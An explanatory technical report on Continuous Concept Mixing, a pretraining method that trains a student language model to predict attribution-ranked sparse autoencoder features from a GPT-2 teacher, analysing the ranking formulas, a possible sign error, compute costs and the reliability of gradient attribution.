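# Deriving language-model pretraining targets from a reference model's sparse autoencoder features

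## What are sparse autoencoder features, and how can they become pretraining targets?

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training a language model. The model is trained on a large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. This objective is called next-token prediction, and it remains the standard one.

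Some researchers train a language model to predict both the next token and features of another model's internal state. The other model, the teacher, is already trained and processes the same text as the model in training, the student. A separate network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), represents the teacher's internal state at each token as a short list of active features. A few of those features become labels for the student to predict.

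Most of the direct evidence on this idea comes from one method, Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), which Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*. They write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use an SAE in language-model pretraining. Where they ran no experiment, we can only draw inferences about the student from research on autoencoders in general.

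Their motive is that tokens are often superficial. Much of any text is function words like "the" or "a", and they argue that a model that learns only by predicting such tokens needs a great deal of training before it picks up abstract concepts and longer-range reasoning. They also point to signs that trained models already hold high-level concepts in their internal states. If so, a new model could receive some of those concepts directly instead of rediscovering them all from raw text. The claim about function words is open to some doubt, since an easy function word soon produces very little loss and so has little effect on the weights. The argument is a reason to try the method, but only the experiments can show whether it works.

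### Hidden states and distillation

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. The GPT-2 model used as the teacher in CoCoMix has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Partway through the stack, the hidden state at each position reflects the token there and information the model has extracted from earlier tokens.

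Knowledge distillation is the usual way to train one model using another. The student model learns from the teacher model's output probabilities as well as from the text. If the text continues with "car", for example, the teacher may have assigned some probability to "truck" and almost none to "piano", and the student learns from all of these probabilities instead of only from the word that appeared. Tack and colleagues compare their method mainly against distillation. In their version of distillation, the training loss is the next-token loss plus 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions, which measures how far one distribution is from the other.

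This kind of distillation trains the student on the teacher's final predictions but not on the intermediate states that produced them. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, which matters when the teacher is the smaller model, as it is for two of the three CoCoMix students.

SAE features are one of several candidates for a richer target. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists others: predicting several future tokens at once through separate output heads, only the relative order of future tokens, a concept that spans several tokens, or a compressed summary of the text to come. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) groups different surface forms of one idea, so that "mom", "mommy" and "mother" all count as the concept MOTHER. CoCoMix instead uses the units that the autoencoder learned from the teacher's hidden states as labels, so nobody writes down a list of concepts.

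### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues identify polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as a key barrier. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents far more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in the same space. A feature would then be a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and no single coordinate would correspond to it.

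An SAE is meant to recover those directions. It has many more units than the hidden state has coordinates, and a constraint allows only a few units to be active at once. Each unit is called a latent, and the full set is called the dictionary. CoCoMix uses an SAE from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, who described their training recipe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and released a suite of SAEs for GPT-2. The SAE in CoCoMix has a dictionary of C = 32,768 latents, about 43 for each coordinate of the hidden state.

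Write **h** for the teacher's hidden state at one token. The autoencoder processes it in three steps:

$$\mathbf{c}^{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \mathbf{c} = \text{TopK}(\mathbf{c}^{\text{pre}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder, which runs first, subtracts a learned offset from the hidden state and multiplies the result by a matrix. This gives each latent a number called its pre-activation. A high pre-activation means that the hidden state points strongly in the direction of that latent's encoder weights.

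The TopK step then keeps the K_SAE largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. The resulting values are the latents' activations. For example, if five latents have pre-activations of 3.1, 0.2, −0.5, 2.4 and 0.9 and K_SAE is 2, their activations are 3.1, 0, 0, 2.4 and 0. In the CoCoMix autoencoder, K_SAE is 32, so roughly one latent in a thousand is active at any token.

The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the survivors. Each latent owns one column of the decoder matrix, which is a direction in the teacher's space, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its activation, plus the offset. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

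$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2$$

The autoencoder has to approximate any hidden state as a sum of 32 directions out of 32,768, and its loss is low if the teacher combines those same directions in its hidden states. The loss has no term for meaning or for predicting the next token.

Earlier SAEs let any positive latent stay active and enforced sparsity by adding an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of all activations, to the loss. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK because the L1 penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large, and its strength has to be tuned, whereas K_SAE sets the number of active latents directly. In their tests, TopK also reconstructed hidden states better than the plain L1 design at the same sparsity.

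The drawback is that every token gets exactly 32 active latents, whether it is a comma or a key word in an argument, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". CoCoMix inherits this fixed count. The autoencoders that He and colleagues trained on the Qwen3 models instead use JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

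### Why researchers read latents as concepts

Tack and colleagues treat each active latent as a concept, a term that is important to their argument. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, contrasts them with concept bottleneck models, an older design in which people specify the concepts before training. An SAE learns its own concepts, and a person or another model interprets each latent afterwards by looking at the text on which it fires.

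Gao and colleagues tested that reading in several ways, mostly on GPT-2. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for properties that a good dictionary should contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. The best latents did substantially better than the best raw coordinates of the hidden state. They also removed latents one at a time and measured how much of the model's output changed over the next 16 tokens. Removing a latent had an effect equivalent to shifting about 10 to 14 percent of the output scores, compared with 60 percent for removing a raw coordinate. The second result is more relevant to pretraining targets because it concerns a latent's effect on the teacher's predictions and doesn't depend on anyone's description of the latent.

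The descriptions of features are less reliable. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature, found in earlier work, that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" still earned a high interpretability score, because the scoring barely penalized overly broad explanations. Their own automatic method describes a latent by short token patterns. For one latent, the patterns were right 97 percent of the time that they predicted firing, and caught 56 percent of the actual firings. For another, the figures were 6 and 5 percent. A few tokens can therefore capture the pattern behind some latents, while others follow a more complicated pattern or no clear one. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a large fraction of the firings they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

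This may matter less for training a student than it seems, because a label needs to be informative and predictable from the text, but people don't need to be able to name it. However, the argument that CoCoMix teaches *abstract* concepts depends on the latents being abstract, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that they are useful coordinates.

### The CoCoMix pipeline

Tack and colleagues use the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the teacher and take its hidden states from layer 6 of 12. For each token of the training text, the autoencoder turns the hidden state into pre-activations and 32 activations.

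An active latent describes the current context but may have little to do with what follows. Tack and colleagues therefore rank the latents by attribution score, which estimates how much each one influences the teacher's prediction of the actual next token, and use the top four (K_attr = 4) as concept targets. These labels depend on the next token, so they contain a trace of information that the student doesn't have, since it sees only the text up to the current position.

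The student is a GPT-2-style transformer, trained from scratch in three sizes. A linear prediction head maps the hidden state at a chosen layer to one score for each of the 32,768 latents, and a second loss term, added to the next-token loss, rewards high scores for the four targets. The head is attached at layer 4 of 8 in the smallest student, which has 69 million parameters, and at layer 6 of 24 in the two larger ones, which have 386 million and 1.38 billion. In the smallest student, the head is a 512 by 32,768 matrix with nearly 17 million weights, about a quarter of the model's parameters.

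CoCoMix then feeds the predictions back into the student. It keeps only the student's largest concept scores (32 of them, going by the paper's parameter count) and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which compresses them into one vector of the same size as a hidden state. This vector is the "continuous concept" of the method's name. It goes into the sequence as an extra position next to the token it belongs to, so that the remaining layers receive

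$$(\mathbf{h}_1, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_1, \mathbf{h}_2, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_2, \ldots, \mathbf{h}_t, \hat{\mathbf{c}}_t)$$

where **h** now stands for the student's own hidden states and **ĉ** for the compressed predictions. Later layers can attend to a concept vector separately from the token beside it. Tack and colleagues also tried the simpler alternative of adding the concept vector to the hidden state, and interleaving did better. The vectors come from the student's predictions and never from the true labels, so once training ends the student generates text without the teacher or the autoencoder.

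Interleaving doubles the sequence length for every layer above the insertion point, and Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more computation than plain next-token prediction. Papernotes' *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, a third-party summary of the published paper, gives figures for the 69-million-parameter student that work out to about 17 percent more computation for the same number of tokens. The increase should be considerably larger for the bigger students, because 18 of their 24 layers process the doubled sequence, compared with 4 of 8 in the small one. A rough count of the weights each token passes through, based on the published dimensions, reproduces the 17 percent for the small student and gives roughly 60 to 70 percent for the other two. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't necessarily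 reduce total computation.

If the student learns the teacher's concepts, raising one of its concept scores by hand should change its text in the way the latent's description suggests. Tack and colleagues tried this with the 386-million-parameter student and raised the same latent in GPT-2's autoencoder for comparison. When they turned up a latent they describe as related to site addresses, both models answered a prompt about the best platform for buying tickets with web addresses. Other cases are less convincing. When they turned up the "Phone" latent on the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", GPT-2 wrote about Android devices but the student wrote about data in a relational database, which Tack and colleagues still count as a success. These few chosen examples suggest that some latents keep their meaning in the student, but they don't show how many do.

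### The autoencoder's own training conditions

Tack and colleagues used an existing autoencoder without modifying it. Two of its properties could matter for a student model, although nobody has measured their effect.

The autoencoders were trained on shorter passages than the CoCoMix students. Gao and colleagues trained all their autoencoders on 64-token passages, and remark that this may be too short to bring out the most interesting behaviour of GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing such features, lists the same setting for another autoencoder in the GPT-2 release, with OpenWebText as its training data. In the main experiments, the CoCoMix students also train on OpenWebText, but in passages of 1,024 tokens. Most positions the autoencoder labels therefore have more preceding context than any position in its training data. Its dictionary plausibly has few latents for properties that emerge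 only over long stretches of text, which would be a drawback for a method meant to help with long-range dependencies.

The other is the layer. Gao and colleagues chose layer 8 for their own GPT-2 experiments because they expected a layer near the end to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. CoCoMix uses layer 6 and reports no comparison between layers. The measurements of latent quality described above come mostly from layer 8, so they are only indirect evidence for the quality of the layer 6 dictionary.

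### The preprint and the published version

CoCoMix first appeared in a February 2025 preprint, whose abstract claims that it consistently outperforms next-token prediction, distillation and the insertion of pause tokens. Pause tokens are learned filler positions that give a model extra computation but carry no concept. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2026), the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, leaves pause tokens out of its abstract. Papernotes still lists CoCoMix's advantage over pause tokens among the results, so the change may be one of emphasis.

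The Papernotes summary also gives a different formula for ranking latents. In the preprint, the attribution score multiplies a gradient by each latent's pre-activation, which Tack and colleagues chose in order to capture latents that the TopK step had set to zero. In the summary, the gradient is multiplied by the activation, which is zero for all but 32 latents. The difference could be a revision or an error in the summary. It affects which latents can become labels, because under the preprint's formula the student may have to predict a concept whose latent the autoencoder set to zero.

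## How do activation and attribution rankings choose concepts for a token?

CoCoMix chooses four concept targets per token by ranking latents, and Tack and colleagues tried two ways to rank them. Activation ranking orders latents by how strongly they activate, while attribution ranking orders them by attribution score. CoCoMix uses attribution ranking, which produced the better student in the one experiment that compared the two.

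### Ranking by activation

Activation ranking takes the K_attr latents with the largest values after the TopK step. Suppose latents A, B and C are active at a token, with activations of 6, 2 and 3. The order is A, C, B, so if K_attr were 2, the labels would be A and C. Ranking by pre-activations would give the same labels, because TopK keeps the largest values and leaves them unchanged.

An activation measures how much a latent contributes to the reconstructed hidden state. If all decoder directions have length one, as is common, the activation is the length of that contribution, and the top labels are the largest components of the teacher's state at that token.

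A strongly active latent may have little to do with the next word. Papernotes illustrates this with the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", where the active latents might represent ticketing, website addresses, phone apps and prices. The ticketing latent could easily be the strongest, since the sentence is about tickets. But "website" and "app" both fit a sentence about tickets, so the ticketing latent does little to make one more likely than the other.

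### Deriving the attribution score

Write L for the teacher's loss on the actual next token, as a function of the latents' values at the current position:

$$L(\mathbf{c}) = -\log f(x_{t+1} \mid D(\mathbf{c}), \mathbf{h}_{<t})$$

Here D is the decoder, **h** with the subscript <t stands for the teacher's hidden states at earlier positions, and f is the rest of the teacher: the layers above the one that the autoencoder reads, plus the output layer. For a small change δ in the latents' values, a first-order expansion gives

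$$L(\mathbf{c} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \approx L(\mathbf{c}) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}$$

Removing latent i means changing its value from c_i to zero, so δ_i is −c_i and the other entries of δ are zero. The loss then changes by

$$L(\text{without } i) - L(\mathbf{c}) \approx -c_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}$$

If this number is positive, the teacher would predict the next token less well without the latent, so the latent was helping. An active latent has a positive value, so a helpful one has a negative gradient, and the product of the two is negative. The quantity on the right estimates how much the latent helps, and its minus sign makes the estimate positive for a helpful latent.

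If the three latents have gradients of −0.05 for A, −0.4 for B and +0.2 for C, their estimated help is 0.3, 0.8 and −0.6. The loss is a negative logarithm, so raising it by 0.8 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.45. Removing B would therefore cut that probability by more than half, although B has the weakest activation of the three. Removing A, which has the strongest activation, would cut it by about a quarter. C's negative value means that it is making the teacher's prediction worse.

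The direct way to measure these effects would be to set a latent to zero, run the upper half of the teacher again and compare the losses. That takes 32 extra runs per token for the active latents alone. The gradient gives an estimate for every latent from a single backward pass, because

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\hat{\mathbf{h}}} L$$

where **d**_i is latent i's decoder direction and the second factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstructed hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers. Once the backward pass has produced that vector, each latent costs one dot product. The price is an assumption that the loss changes along a straight line as the latent's value falls to zero, which is only roughly true.

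### How the labels depend on the next token

Activation labels come from the teacher's hidden state at a position, which depends only on the text up to that position. The student receives the same text, so with enough capacity it could in principle predict the labels perfectly.

Attribution labels also depend on the next token, because that token appears in the loss. The same context can therefore produce different labels when it continues differently. The gradient shows how. If s_v is the teacher's raw output score for token v, and p_v the probability it gives that token, then

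$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \sum_v p_v \frac{\partial s_v}{\partial c_i} - \frac{\partial s_{x_{t+1}}}{\partial c_i}$$

A latent has a negative gradient when it raises the score of the actual next token more than it raises the probability-weighted average score of all tokens. For example, a ticketing latent that raises the scores of "website" and "app" equally has a gradient near zero whichever of them comes next.

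Suppose the teacher gives "website" a probability of 0.8 and "app" 0.2. A website latent with an activation of 1 adds that amount to the score of "website", and a phone latent does the same for "app". If the text continues with "website", the website latent has an estimated help of 0.2 and the phone latent −0.2. If it continues with "app", they have −0.8 and 0.8. Over many such contexts, if the teacher's probabilities are right, the website latent will be the top label 80 percent of the time and the phone latent 20 percent. The student cannot predict which label applies each time, so the best it can do is learn those proportions. In a case this simple, predicting the concept is the same as predicting the next token with different labels.

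The website latent's scores in this example also average to zero when weighted by the teacher's probabilities, since 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The same is true for every latent in every context, because the probabilities always sum to one and a latent can only move probability from some tokens to others. The student can still learn which latents often reach the top four, since some latents affect the choice between likely tokens much more than others. But a latent's score on a particular occasion depends on which token followed.

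Attribution labels depend on the next token, but this gives the student no unfair advantage in evaluation, because the labels enter only the training loss. The dependence does fit poorly with the motive for the method, which was that many tokens are superficial. When the next token is "the", attribution favours latents that make "the" more likely, and these may well represent grammar rather than anything abstract. Activation labels don't have this problem. Attribution also yields four labels at every token, even when the teacher found the token easy to predict. All the gradients shrink in proportion to the probability that the teacher gave to other tokens, so when it gave the correct token 99 percent, every score is close to zero. The four highest-scoring latents still become labels, and they are treated the same as labels from a token that the teacher found difficult. Both points are inferences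 from the formula, and Tack and colleagues report no breakdown of labels by type of token.

### The sign in the published formula

With L for the teacher's loss, as before, the preprint's attribution scores are

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{c}^{\text{pre}} \odot \nabla_{\mathbf{c}} L(\mathbf{c})$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The preprint writes L out in full, with a minus sign that belongs to the logarithm, and Tack and colleagues confirm in the accompanying text that they use the gradient of the loss. They then take the latents with the K_attr largest scores as labels.

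Taken literally, this score ranks the latents in reverse. It is a latent's value times the loss gradient, which equals the latent's estimated help with the sign reversed, so the latents that raise the loss most score highest. In the example, C scores 0.6, A −0.3 and B −0.8, so the first label would be C, the only one of the three that raises the teacher's loss.

Tack and colleagues almost certainly did not intend that. They want the concepts that matter most for predicting the actual next token, and they credit CoCoMix's results with larger students to its selective use of "useful concepts". The simplest explanation is a notation error. Multiplying an input by a gradient is an established way to explain classifiers, but researchers usually take the gradient of the correct class's score, so a positive product means that the input raised that score. Using the loss instead reverses the sign.

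Tack and colleagues may instead have ranked latents by the absolute value of the score. This would fit their description of attribution as a measure of influence, since a harmful latent also has influence. Papernotes gives a similar explanation, that a concept deserves to be a label if a small change in it has a large effect on the loss. However, its formula has the same sign as the preprint's and no absolute value. The abstract that Tack and colleagues published with the conference version contains no formula.

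The sign is unclear from these written descriptions. The preprint links to a code folder in Meta's RAM repository, although Papernotes lists no public code. The line in that folder that computes the score would resolve the question.

In the ticket example, the literal formula would swap the labels. The phone latent would be the top label whenever "website" came next, which is 80 percent of the time, and the student would learn to predict the concept that belongs to the less likely word. The labels are less misleading when there are more than two candidates. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each has one latent that raises its score. The literal formula would pick the most likely word's latent half the time and the second most likely word's latent the other half. Those concepts are still relevant, so a student could plausibly benefit from labels with the wrong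 sign. Good results for CoCoMix therefore don't prove that the sign in the code is right.

The steering examples add weak evidence that the labels point towards the correct token. In the two-word case, a student trained on swapped labels would associate a high score for the website latent with "app", so raising that score should produce text about apps. When Tack and colleagues raised a latent related to site addresses, the student instead wrote a web address, which suggests that the labels weren't swapped. The evidence is weak because they multiplied concept scores by constants from −10 to 10 and the examples don't give the constant used for each text. Also, two words would exchange labels this simply only if they were the only candidates.

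### Latents that did not fire

The gradient in the preprint's formula is with respect to the activation, but Tack and colleagues multiply it by the pre-activation so that inactive latents can also get nonzero scores. An inactive latent still has a decoder direction, and therefore a gradient, which indicates how the loss would change if the latent became active.

A fourth latent in the example, D, is inactive, with a pre-activation of 1 and a gradient of −0.9. Switching it on at a value of 1 would lower the loss by about 0.9 and multiply the probability of the correct token by about 2.5. This estimated help of 0.9 is larger than that of any active latent, so D becomes the first label even though it is not part of the autoencoder's description of the hidden state.

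| Ranking rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | A, C, B, D |
| Estimated help, using pre-activations | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.9 | D, B, A, C |
| Estimated help, using activations | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | B, A, D, C |
| Preprint's formula as printed | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 | C, A, B, D |
| Papernotes' formula as printed | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | C, D, A, B |
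| Absolute value, using pre-activations | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | D, B, C, A |

With two labels per token, ranking by activation would select A and C, while ranking by estimated help, computed with pre-activations, would select D and B. The preprint's printed formula would also select A and C, but only because of the numbers in this example.

The score estimates how much an active latent helps the teacher predict the next token, or how much an inactive one would have helped. A label like D is a concept that would have helped, but that the teacher did not use or used too weakly to pass the TopK step. This could be an advantage when the student is larger than the teacher, since some labels would point to things the teacher missed.

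It could also add noise. The dictionary has 32,736 inactive latents at every token, 1,023 for each active one, and some will probably favour the next token by chance. An inactive latent's pre-activation can't exceed that of the weakest active latent, which limits this effect, but its gradient has no such limit. Tack and colleagues don't report what share of the labels came from inactive latents.

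Negative pre-activations cause another problem. If an inactive latent has a pre-activation of −1 and a gradient of +0.5, its estimated help is 0.5, which would put it ahead of A. But this estimate assumes the latent is set to −1, which would subtract its direction from the hidden state. The autoencoder would hardly ever produce such a state, because it keeps only the 32 largest of 32,768 values. The latent would become a label because the text points away from the feature it represents. The printed formula doesn't exclude these cases, although the code might.

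The activation-based formula in Papernotes avoids both problems. With that formula, attribution would mostly reorder the same 32 latents that activation ranks. Here too, the scoring code would be better evidence of which formula was used than either text. If the experiment that compared the rankings used the preprint's formula, attribution differed from activation in both its criterion and the set of latents it could choose from, and either difference could explain the better result.

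### Where the gradient is measured

In the preprint's formula, the teacher's upper layers receive D(**c**), the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of the original hidden state at the current position. The gradient is therefore computed at a slightly altered state. This state lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so no latent's attribution can include the effect of the missing part. If that part matters to the prediction, the teacher will assign different probabilities to the next token, and the gradients will differ from those at the original state.

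The formula also counts only a latent's effect on the next token. Later positions in a transformer can attend to earlier ones, so a latent may represent information that the teacher stores at one token and uses fifty tokens later. The formula leaves out that later use. By contrast, when Gao and colleagues removed a latent, they measured the effect on the next 16 tokens. A one-token attribution score is an odd choice for a method meant to help with long-range dependencies, although it is simple and takes little compute.

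The code may not compute exactly what the formula describes. The formula replaces the hidden state at one position and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The easiest way to process a whole passage would be to replace the hidden states at all positions, add up the losses and run one backward pass. Each position would then attend to reconstructed versions of the earlier states. Each latent's gradient would also include its effect on every later token in the passage, so the labels would depend on the rest of the passage and not just on the next token. To follow the formula exactly, a program could run the upper layers twice, once on the original states and once on the reconstructions, and let each reconstructed position attend only to the original versions of earlier positions. Tack and colleagues don't say which method they used.

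### What labelling costs

Activation labels take little compute because the teacher can stop at layer 6. Each token passes through six of the teacher's twelve layers, which have about 42 million weights, and then through the encoder, which has another 25 million. At two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, that comes to about 0.14 billion operations per token.

Attribution also requires passing the reconstruction through the rest of the teacher (the upper six layers and the output layer) and passing the gradient back through them. The backward pass takes about as much compute as this part of the forward pass, because the teacher's weights stay fixed and only the gradient with respect to the hidden state is needed. Multiplying that gradient by all 32,768 decoder directions adds 0.05 billion operations. The total is about 0.51 billion operations per token, nearly four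 times the compute for activation labels. An exact version of the formula would require running the upper layers twice, which adds about a sixth to this total.

Training a student takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The following estimates use the preprint's model dimensions and include the longer sequences in the student's upper layers. They leave out the computation of attention scores, which is relatively small.

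| Student | Training, operations per token | Activation labels, share of training cost | Attribution labels, share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million parameters | 0.5 billion | 28% | 106% |
| 386 million | 3.7 billion | 4% | 14% |
| 1.38 billion | 13.7 billion | 1% | 4% |

The choice of ranking makes almost no difference to total compute for the largest student, but for the smallest, producing attribution labels takes about as much compute as training the student on them. Ordinary distillation uses about 0.25 billion operations per token, which is between the two rankings, because it needs the teacher's full forward pass but no backward pass.

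Counting the computation needed for attribution labels can reverse a claim about efficiency. Papernotes reports 2.88 × 10^18 operations for the 69-million-parameter baseline on 20 billion tokens and 3.37 × 10^18 for CoCoMix. That is about two operations per parameter per token, so the figures appear to cover only the student's forward pass. Papernotes also reports that CoCoMix needed 141 billion tokens to match what next-token prediction reached with 200 billion, and concludes that CoCoMix used less computation in total. If that comparison also concerns the smallest student, as the context suggests, CoCoMix used less computation for the student's own training, but about two thirds more than the baseline once the attribution labels are included.

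Reusing the labels would reduce the overhead. All three students have the same teacher, autoencoder and tokenizer, so every training run on the same text could use one set of labels. With 32,768 concepts, a label takes 15 bits, so four labels per token fit in 8 bytes, and the labels for 200 billion tokens fit in 1.6 terabytes. Storing a teacher's complete output for distillation would take far more space, since GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens at every position. Tack and colleagues don't say whether they stored their labels or recomputed them for each run.

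## How reliably does attribution find the concepts that matter?

An attribution score only estimates the effect of removing a latent. Researchers have also removed or changed SAE latents directly, almost always to explain a model that was already trained. None of the studies below trained a student language model on the latents it selected, so their implications for CoCoMix's labels are inferences. Here, a latent counts as helpful if removing it would make the teacher's prediction worse, regardless of the sign in CoCoMix's printed formula.

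### Estimated and measured effects

Nanda introduced the gradient shortcut in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching, an older method that changes one internal value at a time and reruns the model after each change. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) checked the shortcut on SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. They used 30 sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model has to continue with "do" or "does". They replaced a latent's value with the one it takes when the subject has the other grammatical number, measured how much the model's preference between the two verbs changed, and compared that change with the gradient estimate.

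The estimates were generally good. The main exceptions were the first layer's feed-forward output and the early layers' hidden states, where the estimates were too low. Marks and colleagues show the agreement in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. CoCoMix takes its latents from the middle of the teacher, where this result suggests that the plain gradient works reasonably well. However, choosing between two verb forms is a much narrower test than predicting the next token of arbitrary text.

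Marks and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring latents mattered as a group. Fewer than 100 latents and autoencoder error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, and removing only a few of them eliminated the ability. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the performance. People also rated latents for interpretability on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 62 for the 30 highest-scoring latents for verb agreement, 82 for those for a task about people's professions, and 53 for random latents. These ratings are encouraging if labels are meant to be concepts, but Marks and colleagues were only analysing a finished model, and they selected latents for a whole task, whereas CoCoMix selects them for a single token.

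The gradient estimate can be less accurate for larger parts of a model. *RelP* (2025) reports that for the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the estimate had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effect. Replacing the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation raised the correlation to 0.956. The 0.006 figure probably doesn't apply to single latents, because a linear estimate works best for small changes and a single latent is a much smaller change than a whole block's output.

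The choice of attribution method can still change the selection substantially. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of finished models with two methods, RelP and a form of integrated gradients (explained below). The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the components that either method selected as most important for a given task, 23 percent were selected by both. For individual neurons, the figure was 16 percent. If SAE latents behave similarly, a different method would give the student quite different labels.

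### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient measures the effect of a small change from the latent's current activation, but removing the latent sets its activation to zero. Suppose "website" and "app" are the only plausible next words and would be equally likely without a certain latent. The latent's activation of 6 adds 6 to the score of "website", which raises the word's probability to 99.75 percent. If "website" is the actual next word, removing the latent raises the loss by 0.69. The gradient at the current activation is only −0.0025, so the estimated help is 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015, about 47 times too small. The estimate is so low because the effect has saturated, meaning that a slightly weaker activation would lower the loss nearly as much.

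Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several values between zero and the current one:

$$L(\text{without } i) - L(\mathbf{c}) \approx -c_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}\right|_{c_i \,\to\, \frac{n}{N}c_i}$$

Marks and colleagues use N = 10 steps. In the example, this gives an estimate of 0.85, about a quarter too high but far better than 0.015. They found that integrated gradients significantly improved the estimates for the early components where the plain gradient had failed.

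This example exaggerates the problem for CoCoMix, which uses only the order of the latents at each token. Here the saturation comes from the output probabilities and shrinks every latent's estimate by the same factor, so the order is still correct. The order can be wrong when saturation occurs inside the teacher's upper layers, for example in an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token. That affects only some latents, so an important one could fall out of the top four.

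More accurate labels would take more compute. By the same rough count as the earlier estimates, plain attribution takes 0.5 billion operations per token, and ten-step integrated gradients would take about 3.4 billion. The latter is a quarter of the compute needed to train the largest student and nearly seven times that needed to train the smallest. Removing each of the 32 active latents in turn would take somewhat more, about 5.5 billion operations, but would measure each latent's effect on the next token directly. RelP would take less because it needs only one backward pass. *RelP* found that the method explained a model's behaviour about as well as integrated gradients when each was used to select SAE latents, though this was again in a finished model.

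### Latents that back each other up

Removing latents one at a time can make important latents appear useless when they duplicate each other. Suppose that latents E and F both indicate that the text is a web page, each with an activation of 1, and that a unit in the teacher's upper layers responds fully once their sum reaches 1, which lowers the loss by 0.6. Removing either latent leaves the sum at 1, so the loss doesn't change, but removing both would raise it by 0.6. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses missed causes as a general challenge for interpreting neural networks through counterfactuals, which test what would have happened without some part.

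The plain gradient is also zero for both latents, because the sum is well above the point where the unit stops responding to further increases. Integrated gradients don't fix this if only one latent shrinks at a time. If all the latents shrink together, the sum falls below 1 for part of the path, and ten steps then give E and F an estimated help of 0.3 each. Shrinking them together also takes less compute, since one backward pass per step covers every latent.

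The backup can also be at an earlier token. CoCoMix's formula leaves the teacher's hidden states at earlier tokens unchanged, so the upper layers can often get the same information from them. This is especially likely for properties that hold over a long stretch of text, such as its topic or language, because many positions contain them. Removing such a property at one token would hardly affect the prediction, so its latents would rarely become labels. This bias would be a problem for a method meant to teach abstract concepts, but nobody has measured whether CoCoMix has it.

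### Latents that detect an input and latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied how often the latents that detect an input also change the output. They sampled 100 random latents from each layer of two finished models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They gave each latent an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they greatly amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely those 20 tokens became.

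Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

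A latent that only detects the current token would make a poor label, because the student can already see that token. This is a reason to rank latents by their effects. However, Arad and colleagues did not test gradient attribution, and their output score measures something different from it. When they strongly amplified the "primary" latent, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". The latent therefore affects the next token, though not by promoting the words in its own list. If a text contained "primary school", attribution could rank this latent highly despite its low output score.

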